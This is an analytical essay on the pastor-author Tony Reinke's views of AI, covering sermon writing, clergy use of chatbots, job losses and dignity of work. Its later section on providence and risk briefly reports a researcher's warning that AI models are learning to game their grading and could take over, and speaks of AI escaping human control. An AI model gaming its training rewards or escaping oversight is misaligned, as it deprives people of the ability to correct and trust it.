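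One pastor Reinke describes, a friend of his, falls short of that standard. He researches with ChatGPT, dictates his own points into his phone, and has the chatbot turn them into an organised first draft in ten seconds. The points are his, but he has handed over some of the wording, which Reinke counts as digestion. Piper might object too. He said he was "appalled" at the thought of a pastor adjusting a first draft by ChatGPT, since the New Testament requires pastors to be able to teach. Reinke reports his friend's method without criticism, yet he warns seminary students that they are failing if AI writes their papers or sermons. Early in the lecture he promised to come back to where the line is, but he ended with the eight marks without drawing one.

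The estimate also matters for other kinds of writing. Many essayists find out what they think by drafting, and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has skipped the thinking that the essay was for. The writer loses something in these cases, but the reader may not. Someone who needs clear instructions for a washing machine does not care whether the author absorbed them. A poem about grief is closer to a sermon, since many readers would feel cheated if they learned that nobody had grieved.

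Reinke does not address AI art in the lecture or in his interviews of 2022 and 2023. Art comes up in the lecture only when he quotes Elon Musk, who lists special artwork among the few things that will stay scarce, and when he summarises C. P. Snow on the humanities. An answer could draw on the book's first chapter, where Reinke quotes the novelist and essayist Wendell Berry, who says that loving one's neighbour takes skill, including skill in making pictures, songs and stories. Nunes (2025), in *Honouring human creativity in an age of AI*, goes further, writing that artists learn slow looking and slow making, and that the church needs them more than ever as people grow dependent on AI.

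### Quick answers and slow growth

In 2023, Reinke raised a related worry about Christians who take their problems to a chatbot, that it makes every difficulty seem to have an immediate fix. He had talked with many companies building AI, some of them for Christians, and thought much of this work was based on a misunderstanding of spiritual formation, the slow growth of a Christian's character and faith. He said God usually sends people through seasons of pain and darkness, when answers are few and God himself may seem to withdraw. They work through these seasons with other people, at what Reinke called God's "agricultural pace".

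By 2025 Reinke sounded friendlier to AI. He described, without objection, a chatbot that acts as a Bible counsellor, and he also described a church youth ministry that prints cards for students to give to their friends. Each card has the question "What is the meaning of life?" on one side and a code that opens a chat with a bot on the other. The bot answers briefly from Scripture, takes follow-up questions and eventually invites the friend to the next youth gathering. This use fits his earlier warning, because the quick answer can bring a teenager into a community where slower growth is possible. The counselling bot fits it less well, since a lonely user could rely on it and never meet another Christian. In 2023 Reinke had suggested testing any technology by asking, "Am I becoming a more loving person?"

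Private answers from AI may also reach people whom no pastor would. An AI expert told Moore that people admit things to a machine that they would hide from a person, including guilt and questions about death. This reminded Moore of Nicodemus, who came to Jesus at night.

### Could God use a bot's sermon?

Since Reinke believes that God governs every chatbot's output, he has to allow that God could use a machine's sermon to convert someone. Nothing in the lecture rules this out, and he found his own AI devotionals helpful. But God can bring good out of something people should not do, as Reinke believes God did with the crucifixion, so this does not settle who should preach.

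It is harder to say why the Holy Spirit would work through a preacher's words but not through the same words from a hologram. Reinke says that the Spirit lives in preachers and directs their speech to meet people's needs. That could explain why a preacher departs from the notes to help someone in the congregation, but not why the Spirit would not work in people listening to a bot. Moore leaves open whether God can raise up children for Abraham from chatbots, alluding to John the Baptist's statement that God could raise them up from stones.

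Listeners may not be able to tell an AI-written sermon from a human one. Moore (2023), in *AI Might Teach, But It Can’t Preach*, recounts how Josh Franklin, a New York rabbi, preached a sermon written by ChatGPT and then asked his congregation to guess the author. They guessed Jonathan Sacks, perhaps the most renowned Jewish preacher of the past twenty years.

Many clergy now use AI tools. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) reports a 2024 Barna Group survey in which 12 percent of senior Protestant clergy were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43 percent saw merit in it for preparation and research. *AI Sermons?* (Anderson, 2026) cites a later survey in which nearly two thirds of church leaders prepared sermons with AI tools. That figure includes Grammarly, which people often use just to correct their prose, so it does not show that most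 pastors let AI write for them. Still, in a post that appears in Anglican Church League's *Can AI Preach my Sermon?* (2026), the blogger Caleb Phelps concludes that churchgoers can no longer assume a human pastor prepared what they hear.

Moore says a chatbot can research, write and perhaps even orate, but it cannot preach. He does not judge preaching by its wording, so he does not think the rabbi's experiment settles anything. He compares a congregation to the parents of a missing soldier, waiting for an officer to come to the door and tell them whether their child is alive. A text message could carry the same news, but he thinks it ought to come from a person. He sees the preacher in a similar role, as Christ's ambassador and a fellow sinner who needed the same rescue. Moore preached his first sermon at about twelve, to people who had taught him in Sunday school. He threw up before and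 after it and calls it awful, yet he believes something happened that evening beyond the words.

Moore's view is close to Reinke's marks, and it suggests why an undetectable fake would still matter. One sermon may not reveal whether the speaker means it, but people who have known their pastor for ten years, at hospital bedsides and funerals, have other evidence. Many members of a very large church see the pastor only on a stage, so they have less of this evidence, and podcast listeners have even less. Reinke, who hosts a podcast, regrets that churchgoers may know their favourite podcaster better than their pastor.

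### How chatbots change the people who use them

Reinke ends the lecture by predicting that AI, "used wisely", will "make good and faithful preachers even better." He thinks lazy or vain users will turn it into an idol, and he trusts that the eight marks will keep preachers from doing so.

Noble doubts that good intentions are enough, because a chatbot changes its users whatever it tells them. He cites the media critic Marshall McLuhan, who compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar carries to distract the watchdog. Here the meat is an accurate answer about the Nicene Creed, which distracts users from how the pause before each reply and the empty text box suggest that someone is there. Noble recalls Eliza, a 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions. A secretary who tried it asked the researcher to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. More recently,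 the theologian Brad Littlejohn asked Claude for help managing his time. It replied that his real problem was anxiety, and he admitted that this was accurate.

Noble also cites a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, in which the share where people expressed views or feelings without wanting information or action rose from 8 to 12 percent between June 2024 and July 2025. In other studies he cites, doctors became more accurate with AI's help but lost some accuracy without it. The research on doctors is more worrying for preachers because it concerns a professional skill. A writer in Modern Reformation similarly argues that pastors who ask only whether AI is more efficient overlook how it deprives them of the slow work that forms them.

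Trevin Wax, writing for The Gospel Coalition, expects that warnings about lost skills won't persuade pastors, because they already use so many other tools. He finds Piper's argument from worship more promising. He may be right about what will persuade them, but pastors who ignore the warnings could still lose the skills.

Reinke can hardly dismiss this objection, since he wrote a book about how phones change their users and said in 2023 that "Technology is always changing us." The objection is strongest against his advice to explore everything AI can do before scaling back. If heavy use changes what people want and what they can do, they will choose their limits after AI has already affected their judgement.

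Some pastors seem to use AI as Reinke hopes. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in such stories, describes Palka, a pastor in Washington who uses ChatGPT nearly every day but never asks it to write a sermon. When working on Colossians, he might ask it what a 25-year-old tech entrepreneur would think on hearing the letter for the first time. Noble is also an avid user and does not want Christians to give AI up. These examples don't show that anyone's sermons have improved, and Reinke offers no evidence that they have. His prediction is most plausible for pastors like Palka, who learned to preach before ChatGPT existed. Students who have a chatbot from their first week at seminary may never form the habits that Reinke says a preacher needs.

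## What does Reinke fear and hope for human work and dignity?

Reinke began his 2025 lecture with a forecast Elon Musk made in September 2024. Musk thought an age of abundance was about 80 percent likely, with AI and robots making goods and services so cheap that everyone could have whatever they wanted. He gave the remaining 20 percent to "human annihilation". Musk said he had to suspend disbelief about AI to sleep well, and that the most likely problem was how people would find meaning once AI did everything better than they could.

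In the text that Desiring God published, Reinke says that "a crisis of human value" keeps Musk awake. That is a fair summary, since Musk called the search for meaning "perhaps the bigger challenge". Reinke asks where people will find purpose "when we're unemployable", mentions that his 2022 book deals with the question, and moves on to preaching. He never discusses the other 20 percent, Musk's figure for the chance of extinction. Musk gave no calculation for his figures, and Reinke may think them absurd, but he neither disputes the risk nor explains why his audience can set it aside.

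### If AI took every job

Reinke says he "war-gamed" mass unemployment on pages 254 to 261 of the book, in the last chapter, which covers how Christians should use technology today. He described the exercise to Crossway in January 2022. He considered the singularity science fiction, but had entered into "the direst forecast" anyway, "just for fun", and supposed that AI takes away all jobs within thirty years. He asked, "Does the church have anything to say?", but the host moved on to Facebook's metaverse before he could answer. In 2025 Reinke told his audience he would skip the subject.

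His other remarks suggest part of an answer. A church that listens to its elderly and disabled members, as he wants churches to do, already has practice valuing people whom employers do not. In 2023 Reinke also advised parents to give their children a moral and vocational vision strong enough to draw them away from their phones. He and his wife took their own children to college campuses from the start of high school and bought them college sweatshirts. If AI took every job, parents would have to rethink the vocational part of that vision but could keep the moral part.

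In 2023 Reinke also said AI would eventually be useful for personal productivity, national defence, medicine and law. If the forecasts proved right, he said, people would get more done at work, "especially if you have a knowledge job". He did not consider that employers may need fewer staff if each person gets more done.

Knowledge workers are the group now in difficulty. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level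 share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The figures on entry-level postings are better evidence that AI is hurting employment than the 1.5 million figure, because they compare industries that use AI heavily with the whole economy. But the companies that use AI most may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic.

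These job losses are partial, and they call for a different response from the one Reinke's scenario of total job loss invites. In Musk's good future, goods cost almost nothing and nobody needs a wage, so only the question of meaning remains. A graduate who can't find work in 2026 still has to pay rent. The losses are also uneven, and one congregation may include both well-paid professionals and young people who can't find a first job. The Washington Institute, which publishes on faith and work, describes unemployment as "spanning congregations" and changing what it means to earn and provide. Church members with jobs could help by paying someone's rent or taking on an apprentice, which they couldn't do if everyone were out of work.

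### Is work good in itself?

An essayist for the Catholic ministry Word on Fire argues that people who lose their work also lose an identity, a community and "the structure that shapes virtue". On this view, work is "a path into purpose and holiness", so automation threatens people's formation as well as their jobs. Musk's age of abundance would therefore be a loss even if it abolished poverty.

A Protestant essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, closely links human labour with good works. Its writer blames Enlightenment thinkers who denied the immaterial world for reducing labour to a means of making wealth and consuming goods. If that history is right, Musk's crisis of meaning began long before AI, and a secure job would not resolve it.

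Reinke comes closest to these accounts when he argues that preparing a sermon changes the preacher. Work could shape a carpenter or a nurse in the same way, but Reinke does not extend the argument to them. If he had, he could have answered Musk in the lecture where he skipped the question.

The argument is harder to make for dull jobs. Patheos' *The Dignity of the Work AI Is Supposed to Liberate Us From* discusses the social scientist Arthur Brooks, who expects AI to make life happier by taking over drudgery and leaving people more time for creativity and relationships. Someone who copies insurance claims between forms might well agree. The Catholic essayist could reply that even tedious work teaches patience and brings people together, though a choir or a football team can also do both.

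Because Reinke finds so much in work, he also has to explain what remains for people who are retired or too ill to work. His view of the church is stronger here, because it gives them a place that does not depend on a job. He could consistently add that work is one of the usual ways people grow, but that their worth comes from God before they have done any work.

### The dangers he names

In one sentence of the 2025 lecture, Reinke lists the dangers of AI as surveillance, the loss of privacy, the reduction of human identity to data, bots that replace human bonds, the loss of skills among workers, and online misinformation. He calls these concerns real and refers his audience to *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 Vatican document that he thinks addresses them well. It is generous of a Reformed teacher to recommend a Catholic document to a Protestant audience, but he adds no analysis of his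 own.

In 2022 Reinke described the metaverse, Facebook's planned virtual world, to Crossway as "a new privatized surveillance state", because whoever ran it could observe people's behaviour as never before. The reduction of people to data also concerns the historian Yuval Noah Harari, one of nine thinkers whom Reinke engages throughout the book. Harari predicts a new religion called "dataism", which gives ultimate authority to the most powerful computing being, a position he says humans once held and AI will soon take.

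In the Crossway interview, Reinke said that people who believe God is dead try to improve themselves through technology. He said this puts them in a race that they all know they will lose, and that divides them into "the users and the used", the augmented and the unaugmented. Anyone who measures their worth by their performance at work, whether or not they believe in God, is in a similar race, which AI has made harder to win.

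The lecture ends with a warning about idols. The Old Testament prophets mocked idols for having no working eyes, ears or mouths. Reinke says that people who turn to AI out of laziness or self-promotion will be trapped by a human-made idol that "can hear and see and speak". He adds that AI is "not necessarily" an idol, since that depends on how people use it.

Reinke does not pursue how a chatbot's ability to answer affects the prophets' argument against idols. In 1 Kings 18, Elijah taunts the prophets of Baal because their god does not answer their shouts. That taunt would fail against a chatbot, which answers within seconds and often correctly. A critic of AI idolatry has to rely on other objections, such as that people built the machine and that it cannot forgive sins or raise the dead. This kind of idolatry is also harder to recognise, because asking a useful machine for advice looks the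 same whether or not the user has begun to trust it as a god.

### Fear as a wish for control

Crossway asked Reinke why stories of technological disaster are so popular. He acknowledged that people enjoy a fright, and he himself likes Cormac McCarthy's bleak novel *The Road*, but he thought the main reason was a love of control. His example was the serious "prepper" with a thousand pounds of dried beans in an underground bunker. Such a person imagines the worst that could happen in order to feel secure once he is ready for it, which Reinke called "the antithesis of faith".

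He saw the same motive in people who want forecasters to tell them which jobs AI will have destroyed in twenty years. He said they hope to learn new skills in time and "cheat the system", which shows a "control freakiness" similar to stocking a bunker with beans. He thought everyone had a little of it. Reinke writes in the book that "Fear sells books", but that he must not stoke more fear, given what he knows about God.

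This advice may help someone who lies awake reading predictions, but it does not answer the fear itself, because a person's motive for studying a danger does not affect whether the danger is real. A prepper may be obsessed with control and still live on an earthquake fault. Reinke accepted this later in the interview, when he said, "There are things to be worried about."

Reinke's favourite texts also count against treating preparation as unbelief. In one of the nine passages on which he builds the book, Noah hears a forecast of disaster, believes it and spends years getting ready. Later in Genesis, Joseph stores seven years of Egyptian grain against a famine. Reinke could reply that God warned both men directly, whereas today's forecasters are guessing. But he encourages planning without revelation himself, since he told his children to watch their grades if they wanted to get into MIT.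 He needs to distinguish making plans from trusting in them, as he already does in his reading of Psalm 20. By that standard, a young accountant who learns a new skill because AI threatens her job is not being faithless.

Some Christians think the church is doing too little to prepare for AI. In a February 2026 column reposted by TaxProf Blog (2026), the writer was alarmed that churches and Christian ministries "seem unwilling or unable to prepare" for the changes AI will bring to work. The columnist was responding to a widely read essay by Matt Shumer, who compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to the virus spreading in China. The following month, on March 11, Reinke was in Seattle preparing to lecture on the origins of industry in Genesis 4 when he heard on ESPN that the city was shutting down. Shumer's essay quickly became controversial, and he may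 be wrong about the timing. But anyone who took the warnings about the virus seriously in February 2020 would have been prudent, whatever their motives.

### Ingratitude as the greater catastrophe

At the end of the 2022 interview, Reinke told Crossway that the "ultimate catastrophe" was people receiving God's kindness through thousands of technological gifts with hearts "too dull to see his generosity", not losing their jobs to AI or being dehumanized by the metaverse. He wanted a listener driving down the highway to thank God for the "ancient sludge" that became the petrol in the engine.

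The ranking makes sense if one shares his beliefs. The suffering from a lost job lasts for a time, but Reinke thinks a person who ignores God is missing what human life is for. He even suspects that safety makes the problem worse, writing in the book that safer technology offers more control and greater predictability and "kills divine thankfulness". An unbeliever has no reason to accept the comparison. Even a believer may doubt that it should guide what Christians talk about, because a church can both give thanks for electricity and help its unemployed members.

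Reinke also treats gratitude as a step toward stewardship. The Center for Faith and Culture's *Readers Choice Nominees 2022* (2022) quotes his account of a progression from facing the sinful habits that technology encourages, through "Tech Gratitude", to "Tech Stewardship", in which people use their tools in love and according to their calling. Reinke told Crossway almost five years ago that if Christians first learned to see God's generosity, then "in a few years" they could have really good discussions about AI. His 2025 lecture is a good discussion of AI and preaching, but it leaves the subject of jobs to the book and most other dangers to the Vatican.

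### Providence and the risk of disaster

Reinke leaves out the danger of an AI takeover, which remains. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's timing could be far too pessimistic, but researchers can look for the behaviour he describes, and diagnosing his motives would not show whether they will find it.

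Reinke's doctrine of providence doesn't settle the matter either. If God governs everything, he does so whether engineers prevent a catastrophe or fail to. A Christian who expects Jesus to return to a living church might conclude that AI will never kill everybody, but that would still leave room for terrible losses. In Genesis, God governs the flood, and only eight people survive it. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer offers comfort about the outcome by writing that God would still be in control "even if artificial intelligence devastates the job market", but we can't infer from this how likely the devastation is.

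Providence gives more guidance on how to act, because Reinke insists that people remain responsible. He wants an inquiry when dead sparrows pile up under a wind turbine, and he writes in the book that "we critique tech because tech does not self-critique". He believes that ethics "will never catch up" with the latest technical possibilities. Even so, he leans against slowing the technology down until people understand it better. Discussing COVID vaccines with Crossway, he urged Christians to ask where a threatening technology fits in the longer history of invention instead of trying to shut it down.

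Reinke's advice to find out everything a technology can do before scaling back to what is helpful is particularly risky here. In the lecture he illustrates it with enriched uranium, saying that people begin to think about using it to generate electricity only when they are certain that it can blast an enemy "into oblivion". That is roughly what happened, and the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki died before the scaling back began. If an AI escaped human control, people might have no later chance to correct the mistake. An inquiry into dead sparrows also comes after the harm, so it is a poor model for dealing with a disaster that could happen only once.

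A response to such risks would probably have to involve governments, but Reinke proposed no public policy on AI in the 2025 lecture or in the interviews of 2022 and 2023. He writes and speaks mainly to individual Christians, families and churches. The book's fourteen ethical convictions are meant to help believers live by faith, and his practical advice in 2023 concerned phones at the dinner table and software that limits what children see. By contrast, the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A Christian who thinks work is good in itself has reason to prefer Sperling's plan to cash payments, though Reinke has not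 taken a side.
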